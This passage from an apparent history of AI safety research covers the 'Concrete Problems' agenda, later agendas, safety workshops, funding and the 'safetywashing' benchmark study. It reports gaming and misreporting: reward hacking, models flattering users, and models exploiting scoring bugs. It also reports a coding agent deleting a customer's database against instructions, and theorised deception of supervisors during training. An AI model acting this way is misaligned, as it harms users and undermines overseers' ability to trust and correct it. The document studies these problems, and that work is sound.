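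The calculation is easy because someone has already supplied the 4. Suppose the designers instead measure damage by counting the objects that end up out of place. On the fast route the robot smashes one vase, and on the slow route it pushes five chairs aside. The fast route then scores 10 − λ and the slow route 8 − 5λ, so smashing the vase scores higher whatever the weight, and a heavier penalty widens the gap. If λ rises above 10, the robot scores best by staying where it is and cleaning nothing.

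Amodei and colleagues saw this difficulty but did not solve it. If the penalty compares the room with its original state, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing anything. It is better to compare the room with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but stopping suddenly can cause harm, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. A spinning fan may also count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designers represent the room.

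"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot's influence, using an existing measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choices carry about what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as little influence, because pressing it is a single yes-or-no choice. A robot under such a penalty might also destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

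Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, like the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research priorities. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain. Amodei and colleagues listed ten partial defences. One is to replace the fixed reward formula with a second system that looks for situations the robot rates highly but a person would rate low. They also suggested experiments with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a test environment in which an agent can distort its own perceptions to appear successful.

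This part of the paper comes closest to the campaigners' fears. Amodei and colleagues noted that when a human supplies the reward, the system may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them" to get it. A reader could easily miss the remark among the details about sensors and game glitches.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when proper checks take too much time or effort to do often. The cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it would save its owner little work if she had to answer a question about every object. The suggested approach lets the agent see its true reward only occasionally and has it learn to predict that reward from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The first experiment could use the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The experimenter would reveal the reward in a random 10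 per cent of attempts and check whether the agent learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward every time. Later experiments would use Atari games.

Safe exploration matters because a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes try things whose results it cannot predict. A cleaning robot can experiment with mopping techniques, for example, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Programmers can guard against the dangers they anticipate, such as by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. For dangers they do not anticipate, Amodei and colleagues drew on a sizable literature about practising in simulation, learning from human demonstrations, and letting the agent explore only where it can recover from any mistake. They proposed a collection of toy environments with many kinds of catastrophe, each of which a clever agent could foresee.

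Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might bring harsh chemicals into an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. The worst of these failures are hard to notice because the system still assigns high confidence to its wrong outputs.

One approach in the paper is to reweight the training data. Suppose 10 per cent of a speech recogniser's training recordings are noisy, and it gets 5 per cent of words wrong in clean speech and 40 per cent in noisy speech. Its average error in training is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 per cent. If half its users are somewhere noisy, their average error is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 per cent. Engineers who know how many users will be somewhere noisy can estimate this error correctly before release by giving each noisy recording five times its old weight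 (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and reducing the weight of the clean ones. But if the training set contains hardly any noisy speech, the estimate for half the users depends on a handful of recordings and is unreliable. The method also assumes that the same sound always has the same correct transcript, which nobody can check without transcripts from the new setting.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it gives accurate confidence estimates on noisy and accented speech, even where it transcribes badly. The experiment would have been worth publishing even if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

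### How openly the agendas named the danger

MIRI published its own machine learning agenda a month later. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight topics, several of which overlap with the five problems. "Impact measures" correspond to side effects, and "informed oversight" roughly to scalable oversight.

Taylor and colleagues mentioned the dangers described in *Superintelligence* on the first page of their introduction. For example, a system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, or it might plan to fill the world with robotic laboratories that work fast and badly damage the biosphere. They also warned that a capable learner would have an incentive to hide faults in its objective, since its programmers would otherwise repair them and the current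 objective would go unmet.

They also set a much higher standard for solutions. A method had to keep working on systems far more capable than any in existence, so they considered it unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing a fact it could discover. One of Amodei and colleagues' ten defences against reward hacking fails this test because it works by preventing the system from understanding how its reward arises.

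MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, explained that MIRI's older work began with the least understood long-term problems, while Amodei and colleagues had begun with those most applicable to current systems, because they were the easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between its older agenda and the new one. It also renamed the older agenda, dropping "superintelligence" from the title, and said it did this to make clear how the two differed.

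Five years later Steinhardt and Schulman wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Nicholas Carlini of Google. They called their list of problems a revised and expanded version of the 2016 one. It covers robustness to rare events and attackers, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help institutions make better decisions. Their examples of disasters came from engineering: Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

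Hendrycks and colleagues defined the field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", but gave self-preservation and power-seeking only one sentence, near the end of the section on alignment. They were franker about deception, writing that a future system trained to win human approval might deceive people simply because deception raises its score. They compared this to the cars Volkswagen designed to cheat emissions tests.

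In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo (OpenAI), Chan (Berkeley) and Mindermann (Oxford) observed that most earlier arguments for catastrophic risk relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI. They added that the few arguments about deep learning were informal and barely engaged with the field's literature. Russell had met the same obstacle among deep learning researchers.

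Their argument starts from how companies train language models. A model first learns from a vast amount of text, then people rate its answers and further training favours the kind they rate highly. Because raters can only reward what looks good to them, a model can gain by exploiting their blind spots. A model that knows enough about its own situation can limit this to cases where nobody is likely to notice.

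Next, a model may learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. Ngo and colleagues cited an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes with keys. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, and when the experimenters reversed this, the agent kept efficiently collecting keys it had no use for. Finally, such a model would have the instrumental incentives that Russell described, and it could act on them by behaving well until training ends. Ngo and colleagues concluded that such systems would be "an existential threat to humanity" if they gained control of companies, weapons or other sources of power.

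The argument depends heavily on the claim that trained networks will plan toward goals of their own over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Ngo and colleagues left open how much existing networks did this, and argued only that it would become much more common. They admitted that many of their concepts were abstract and informal, and have since revised the paper to add newer evidence.

| Agenda | Main contents | How it states the catastrophic concern |
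|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Five accident problems, with experiments | Sets superintelligence aside as unnecessary to the discussion |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Eight alignment topics, many of them little explored | Cites Bostrom's dangers in the introduction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Speaks of long-term risks; mentions power-seeking briefly |
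| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | An argument about how deep learning could produce misaligned AGI | Calls the outcome an existential threat |

Of these four papers, the least open about existential risk came from Google and the most open had an author at OpenAI, so by 2022 a researcher at a leading laboratory could use the word "existential" in a technical paper. The milder paper may have helped make the blunter one acceptable, but language models also improved enormously between the two, and four papers are too few to tell these causes apart.

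### Did the translation lose the point?

The argument for starting with tractable problems is that researchers join when they see something they can do. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) summarised Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps substantially with present problems, and that people can work on it in the same way as other machine learning. If that is right, a researcher's reasons for working on reward hacking hardly matter. The approach also suited machine learning researchers because their careers depended on conference papers, and workshops and papers on these subjects followed.

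One objection is that making the agenda acceptable to machine learning researchers diluted it by leaving out the reason for it. A researcher could make speech recognisers better at judging their own errors without learning that anyone feared a loss of human control, and the result might not apply to a system able to deceive its supervisors.

Some readers took *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a replacement for the older worry about superintelligence. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". It described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today", though important for future systems. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) told readers to put away their plans for underground bunkers. Gizmodo Australia joked that the researchers had chosen a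 cleaning robot over "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us".

*Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a set of course notes from Simon Fraser University, introduces the subject by saying that examples about superintelligent machines seem to many people "far-fetched, more science-fiction than science". It then turns to the paper for the real problems of systems that exist today. Students on such a course would learn that AI safety was a respectable technical subject, but might also come away thinking that the fear behind much of the campaign was slightly silly. The notes are stronger evidence of this attitude than jokes in the technology press.

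The Anthropic co-founder who had canvassed Google Brain came to think that the paper had not chosen "the right problems", and suggested judging it by how well it built consensus. It did well by that standard, but support for it, like support for the 2015 open letter, is weak evidence that anyone believed advanced AI was dangerous.

### Working safeguards that nobody used

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, thought the agenda overlooked how systems fail once companies deploy them. Their short workshop paper, written at New York University's AI Now Institute, compares three of the five problems with real cases. They posted it in January 2024, but its references run only to 2020.

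They used two fatal crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing, and the person meant to supervise the car was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their operators' behaviour but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

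In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida when it failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did nothing, and investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes. Research on off switches offered little on cases like this, in which a person has, in effect, a working off switch and doesn't use it.

Their example for scalable oversight was an IBM Watson tool for recommending cancer treatments. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept its developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. When trials of a new drug led doctors to revise their guidelines for lung cancer, the tool did not change its advice, because only four of the patients had lung cancer. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

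Raji and Dobbe disputed the assumption that side effects happen because a well-meaning designer overlooks something, arguing that a company may know its product harms other people. They cited a lawsuit over Netflix's exposure of private viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They also pointed to harms that occur before a system does anything, such as poor pay for the people who label its data.

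The cases show convincingly that a technical safeguard can work without saving anyone. A better exploration algorithm would not have made Uber's managers check on their drivers. But Raji and Dobbe picked a few cases to illustrate their point, so the cases cannot show how often organisational failures matter more than technical ones. They also left out reward hacking and distributional shift, though distributional shift may well describe what happened when the Tesla encountered a white lorry against a bright sky. Amodei and colleagues had deliberately limited their subject to accidents, and they expressed strong support for work on privacy and fairness.

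As a remedy, Raji and Dobbe proposed consulting more widely with the people a system affects and studying real failures more closely, which would have moved the agenda further from superintelligence. Dobbe later made a similar complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

### The five problems in deployed systems

Reward hacking has turned out to be very common. Ngo and colleagues described a simulated robot hand whose trainers wanted it to grasp a ball. It learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the human raters rewarded it. They also cited studies in which language models trained on human ratings matched their answers to the user's stated opinions.

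The same fault has appeared in systems released to the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that recent models were getting impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code.

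These are also failures of oversight, because in each case an easily obtained score replaced careful judgement. Christiano and Amodei helped develop the modern method of training on human ratings in 2017, a year after describing the problem. Ngo and colleagues call this method the cornerstone of aligning recent models, and their argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from it.

The evidence on the other problems is more scattered. Distributional shift and unsafe exploration had both caused concern on public roads before language models became widely used. Side effects became easier to see once companies gave models control of other software. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The damage was obvious to people, but an automatic penalty would have needed a subtle measure of impact to distinguish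 this deletion from those that programmers request every day.

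## Conference workshops and published papers

Researchers who took up the problems in these agendas needed somewhere to present their results. The quickest venue to set up was a workshop, a meeting on a subject its organisers choose, usually lasting a day and attached to a large conference.

### How a workshop gets onto the programme

Would-be workshop organisers compete for places at a conference. For NeurIPS 2022, they had until June to submit up to three pages about the workshop and two about themselves. Reviewers assessed the proposals, and four workshop chairs made the decisions. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, the chairs (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) asked for an important and topical problem, relevant speakers and plenty of time for discussion. They also asked how a proposal differed from the hundreds of workshops NeurIPS had already held. Successful organisers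 then invited papers and chose among them with their own reviewers. The chairs wanted these papers to present work in progress rather than results that had already appeared at a conference.

The workshop chairs accepted 63 of 106 proposals, or 59 per cent, as Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*. This is far above the acceptance rate for papers at competitive conferences. The chairs also tried to balance research areas, so a proposal's chances depended partly on how many others were in the same area.

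A topic did not need general agreement to be accepted for a workshop. NIPS (2017) encouraged proposals on "controversial issues" and asked only that the subject be relevant to "an appreciable fraction" of its community. NeurIPS (2022) still sought controversy and lively debate, and its programme included a workshop on machine learning and Web3, a proposed blockchain-based version of the internet. Acceptance makes it easier for a student to work on a topic because it shows that a few respected researchers thought it worth a day of their colleagues' time, though it is no evidence that those researchers agreed with the organisers.

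Attendance is also a poor measure of opinion. The first day of the 2022 workshops had 22 to choose from, so people who found AI safety silly could go to a different one, such as the workshop on medical imaging.

### The 2015 symposium

The first major event in the series was Osborne, Weller and Shanahan's *Algorithms Among Us*, held at NIPS in Montreal from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. on 10 December 2015. It was a symposium, a longer session on a broad theme for the whole conference. Its organisers came from Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College London, and the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it, according to Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*.

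Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Sheffield who sat on one of the panels, traced the symposium to a conversation at the NIPS banquet a year earlier. Musk had just compared AI to summoning a demon. In *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016), Lawrence recalled that the comparison seemed ridiculous to people building speech and image recognisers. But those at the table agreed they should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would do it for them. The 2015 committee revived the symposium format and picked this proposal as one of three.

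The organisers gave a similar reason in their description of the event, which CSER's *NIPS 2015* reproduces. They wrote that the field had to engage with public discussion "so as not to become the victim of it", as genetics had. A researcher who didn't fear AI could still support the event to protect the field's reputation.

The afternoon sessions covered jobs, law and privacy. After a break, a panel discussed whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and the evening began with a talk by Bostrom. Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had earlier compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This time he changed Mars to Alpha Centauri, as Krakovna (2015) recounted in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*. Ng argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless.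 Shanahan replied that if nobody knows what happens after five years, nobody can rule out AGI in 20. Shanahan is correct, but his argument gives no reason to expect AGI by then either.

LeCun also thought AGI was too distant to spend time on. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted technical work to start early. Even Ng was glad others were studying the subject, though he didn't want to study it himself.

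Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, concluded that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year, and that most now accepted the value of considering it early. Conn worked for a co-sponsor and was generalising from invited speakers. Conn's conclusion also does not distinguish accepting safety research from worrying about the danger. Ng's position is more informative, because he accepted the research as a legitimate use of other people's time but was as dismissive of the danger as before.

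### From "reliable" to "aligned"

The workshops that followed were narrower and more technical. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped organise "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, the month the paper appeared. His co-organisers were Dietterich, Percy Liang of Stanford, Weller, and two MIRI researchers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor. The call for papers, Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), opened with driverless cars and surgical assistants. The closest it came to the campaign's language was a hope that AI systems would be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoed the 2015 open letter.

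A second edition took place at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Steinhardt, Weller and Liang returned, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto replaced Dietterich and the MIRI researchers. NIPS did not pay speakers' travel costs but let organisers raise money elsewhere, and Steinhardt's *CfP* for this edition (2016) thanked Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The call added the topic of "value learning", or how a machine can learn what people want. NeurIPS's own description, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, left this out and presented the workshop as "reliability engineering".

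CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers at the Barcelona workshop, all described as AI safety research. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out six papers from the whole conference as relevant to long-term safety, and only three of them came from this workshop. One of the three dealt with game-playing systems that learn to avoid a catastrophe, forget about it because they no longer encounter it, and then repeat it. It proposed training a second model to estimate how close the system is to a catastrophe. Krakovna was choosing highlights and may have left out other relevant papers, but the large gap that remains between 29 and three comes from differing definitions of safety.

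ICML's 2017 edition of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* covered similar themes, but a later NIPS workshop had a bolder title, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. It took place in Long Beach on 9 December 2017. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues argued there that systems which "hack" their reward functions were already fairly common, and that the problem mattered more as AI became more capable. They invited work on learning human preferences, on reliability, and on machines and users with limited information. The NIPS programme included a talk on side effects and one by Ian Goodfellow, a well-known deep learning researcher, on adversarial robustness "for aligned AI".

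David Krueger, the former Montréal student who had watched colleagues dismiss Russell, was one of the organisers. Krueger recalls that open mockery had become less common by about 2016. Strangers at conferences who heard that Krueger was trying to stop AI from killing everyone would say that was cool, then describe their own work on computer vision or another subject. This is one participant's memory, but it matches Ng's attitude on the panel. People had begun to treat AI safety as one more speciality, and most felt no need to ask whether its premise was true.

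### The workshops from 2019 to 2022

ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* describes a workshop at ICLR, another leading deep learning conference, that aimed to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety and to make the conference's attendees more aware of the effects of their work. It took place in New Orleans on 6 May 2019 (ICLR, *SafeML2019*), and about 100 people came.

Krakovna, one of the organisers, published an unusually detailed breakdown of the 35 accepted papers in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019). Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system. Five were about interpretability, the study of how a network reaches its outputs. Another 11 covered safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. Only five concerned long-term safety or alignment. In one of these, Krueger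 and colleagues studied systems that make their own task easier by changing the world. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake her early because her choice is then easier to predict.

The panellists thought the two kinds of research overlapped. A system that games its reward has, in effect, found an adversarial example for the reward function. But they cautioned that a solution to a near-term problem may not be general enough to help with alignment. If they were right, the 14 papers on adversarial examples aren't necessarily progress on the long-term problem.

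Two other workshop series began that year at general AI conferences. The first, SafeAI, met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers. A team from IBM won the best paper prize for a method of detecting hidden "backdoors" that an attacker has planted in a neural network. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) lists five sessions, including one on new paradigms and AGI safety and another on automated driving. Its editors included people from Lockheed Martin and the French research institute CEA LIST as well as Cambridge, so the series drew on the older discipline of safety engineering. The other series, AISafety, met at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, 2019),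 and CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019* records the workshop's sponsorship.

The SafeAI workshop received 45 submissions in 2020 and accepted 13 as full papers, as Bang, Barash and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program*. It also accepted 15 posters and two talks. The sessions covered adversarial attacks, safety cases, bias and uncertainty. One paper compared AI systems by their generality, capability and degree of control.

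Both series were still running in 2022, when SafeAI met online in February and AISafety met in Vienna on 24 and 25 July, as Pedroza, Chen and colleagues (2022) record in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*. All five editors of the first SafeAI proceedings were among the nine editors of SafeAI's 2022 volume, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*. The reliability and alignment workshops also shared many organisers. A workshop series can therefore last as much because a small group keeps organising it as because of wider demand.

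The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop was the most explicit about existential risk. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise the subject and discuss it openly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments about it. The organisers evidently thought that researchers needed an incentive to write about the subject, and researchers who wrote these analyses for money may not have believed them.

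Sedghi and colleagues listed the workshop for 9 December, the day of all the virtual workshops. A recording of its panel, Li, Li and Sadigh's *Panel Discussion* (2022), is dated 2 December, but the event probably didn't take place that day.

| Event | Date and place | Papers, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms Among Us (NIPS) | 10 December 2015, Montreal | — |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (ICML) | 23 June 2016, New York | — |
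| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (NIPS) | 9 December 2016, Barcelona | 29 |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence (NIPS) | 9 December 2017, Long Beach | — |
| SafeAI (AAAI) | 27 January 2019, Honolulu | 22 |
| Safe Machine Learning (ICLR) | 6 May 2019, New Orleans | 35 |
| AISafety (IJCAI) | 11–12 August 2019, Macao | — |
| SafeAI (AAAI) | February 2020, New York | 13 full papers, 15 posters |
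| ML Safety Workshop (NeurIPS) | 9 December 2022, online | — |

### The broader impact statements of 2020

Workshops are voluntary, but in 2020 NeurIPS required everyone submitting a paper to the main conference to include a statement of its potential broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the organisers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions for such reasons.

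The idea dates back to at least 2018. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Brent Hecht and colleagues at the Future of Computing Academy, a group of early-career computing researchers, complained that their field advertised the benefits of its work and ignored the harms. They proposed that peer reviewers require papers to discuss both. They were worried about privacy, lost jobs, faked video and damage to democracy, all of which were already in the news. Pressure for the new rule came mainly from such worries about present technology, and much less from fear of losing control of AGI.

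The requirement made thousands of researchers write about the consequences of their work, including many who would never have gone to a safety workshop. But because the statements were compulsory, they are poor evidence of what the researchers thought. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society.

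### Counting the papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, estimated in *The State of Global AI Safety Research* (2024) that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, around 2 per cent of all AI research. Annual output slightly more than quadrupled over the period, growing by 315 per cent.

The growth is impressive, but AI research as a whole was also expanding quickly. If total output had doubled in those years, for instance, safety's share would only have doubled. The Observatory also used a broad definition of safety.

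Five of the 35 papers at the ICLR workshop were about long-term safety. If the same proportion held for the Observatory's 30,000 articles, about 4,300 would be about long-term safety. They would make up 0.3 per cent of AI research, compared with 2 per cent for all 30,000. This rough estimate is probably too high, because Krakovna and the other organisers had made a special effort to attract long-term work.

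The 2022 NeurIPS workshops show the same effect. Only one of the 63 (under 2 per cent) had "safety" in its title. Another seven advertised robustness, trustworthiness, fairness, monitoring or changes in the data a system encounters. Including those brings the total to eight (13 per cent).

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the broad definition in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They found extensive work on practical problems in existing systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability, and saw it as a continuation of ordinary engineering safety. They argued that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and lead people who doubt that risk to oppose safety measures in general.

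That is a reasonable argument about whom the field should welcome, but the review's findings make the large totals weaker evidence of the campaign's success. If much safety research grew out of established engineering concerns, it might have appeared without Bostrom, Russell or the open letter. A narrow count, however, understates the campaign's effect by leaving out people it persuaded who then chose to work on robustness because they could publish it.

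### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A paper meant to improve safety may measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to report progress on safety. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score that combined its results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

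They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For five models with no ties, it is

correlation = 1 − 6*D* ÷ 120

where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the rankings differ only in that two neighbouring models have swapped places, *D* is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher score as an advance in safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Other benchmarks did not fit this pattern. For example, more capable models generally did worse on a test that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger.

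A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capabilities can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better to have, but ordinary commercial progress would have raised those scores anyway. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

Ren and colleagues' results come from language models, so they offer little direct evidence about the robotics or image recognition papers of 2016. They do weaken any argument that a growing number of safety papers shows growing concern, because some of those papers report gains that their authors would have pursued for commercial reasons. Counting only the papers that pass Ren and colleagues' test would not solve the problem, because a defence against adversarial examples might pass easily and its inventor might still agree with Ng's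 remark about Alpha Centauri.

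## Grants, fellowships and university groups

Before a doctoral student could spend several years on AI safety, somebody had to pay the stipend and a professor had to accept the topic. Dewey explained that a typical academic grant covers part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students. Neither the professor nor the students have to already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the grant gives the professor a reason to learn about the subject, and some of the students go on to become professors with students of their own.

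Dewey thought Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain, so its staff talked at length with professors and students to work out suitable projects. They also held a workshop at which grantees and potential grantees gave talks on alignment. Dewey reported that the speakers took to the subject quickly and presented ideas close to their earlier work. But people hoping for a grant have a reason to sound interested, so this is weak evidence that the speakers had changed their minds.

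### The 2015 grants

Soon after the 2015 open letter, which committed its signatories to very little, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how the institute gave out the first part of the money, planned at about $6 million. AI experts reviewed the first round of proposals, and a panel chose the winners in late June. Open Philanthropy, then a GiveWell project, followed the process with Dario Amodei's help and added $1,186,000 after concluding that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. The institute picked 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to share about $7 million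 among them, an average of a little under $200,000 each.

The extra money also let the institute fund short projects and still spend its whole budget. Musk's donation had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, and a one-year project would draw only on the first year's money.

Several recipients were leading figures in the AI establishment. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, proposed to study how a learning system can detect situations its designers did not foresee. Manuela Veloso, a past AAAI president, would work on systems that explain their decisions, and Francesca Rossi, president of IJCAI, also won a grant. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led a project on how machines can learn what people value. Only some projects, such as one at MIRI on superintelligent systems, dealt directly with very capable AI.

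The other grants varied widely. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons. AI Impacts, a small group that later surveyed conference authors, got $49,310. The group expected this and a smaller grant to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

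Writing a proposal takes more effort than signing a letter, so the 300 applications are better evidence that researchers were willing to work on the subject. But they don't show much about what applicants believed, because an economist or a specialist in explainable robots could apply without having any view on extinction.

The programme also did less well with deep learning researchers, the people the campaign most needed. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped university overheads at 15 per cent of each grant. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the money hardly justified the paperwork, and a few with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that this partly explained why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, though its staff never asked those applicants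 why they had left.

### Open Philanthropy's academic grants

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, Karnofsky listed "pipeline building" among the things it might fund, meaning fellowships and similar programmes to produce people who understood both machine learning and its potential dangers. He thought such people could be useful later even if their early research came to nothing. He also thought donors were well placed to give the slow, steady support a new field needs, because they could wait decades for results.

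The largest academic grants went to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records the first. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records a small supplement for graduate students and postdocs. It comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) covers the renewal and gives an amount that Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024.

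| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, launch | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years |
| Percy Liang's group, Stanford | 2017 | about $1.3 million over four years |
| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, Montreal | 2017 | about $2.4 million over four years |
| CHAI, supplement | November 2019 | $200,000 over two years |
| CHAI, renewal | January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years |

The three grants to CHAI come to $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hired machine learning researchers to work with the centre.

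The Montreal grant went to one of the main deep learning groups, where Krueger had watched fellow students dismiss Russell. The Stanford grant went to Liang, who had already helped organise the 2016 reliability workshops and so was at least sympathetic to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy also began to pay doctoral students directly, and named its first seven fellows in 2018. Dewey had high hopes for the fellowships because students who started early would have more time to explore different problems. A fellowship also makes a student less dependent on a supervisor's grants, and therefore on the supervisor's opinion of AI safety.

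### What the Berkeley centre produced

Open Philanthropy chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority, and because he had a good reputation throughout the field. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of this money was already committed. Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year, and the grant provided about $1.1 million a year.

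The staff also recorded a forecast, which set a modest target for a grant meant to help establish a field. They gave a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think its reputation reasonably good.

Four years later the centre had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and about 25 doctoral students, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). It sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, because Russell wanted his approach to become normal in AI rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

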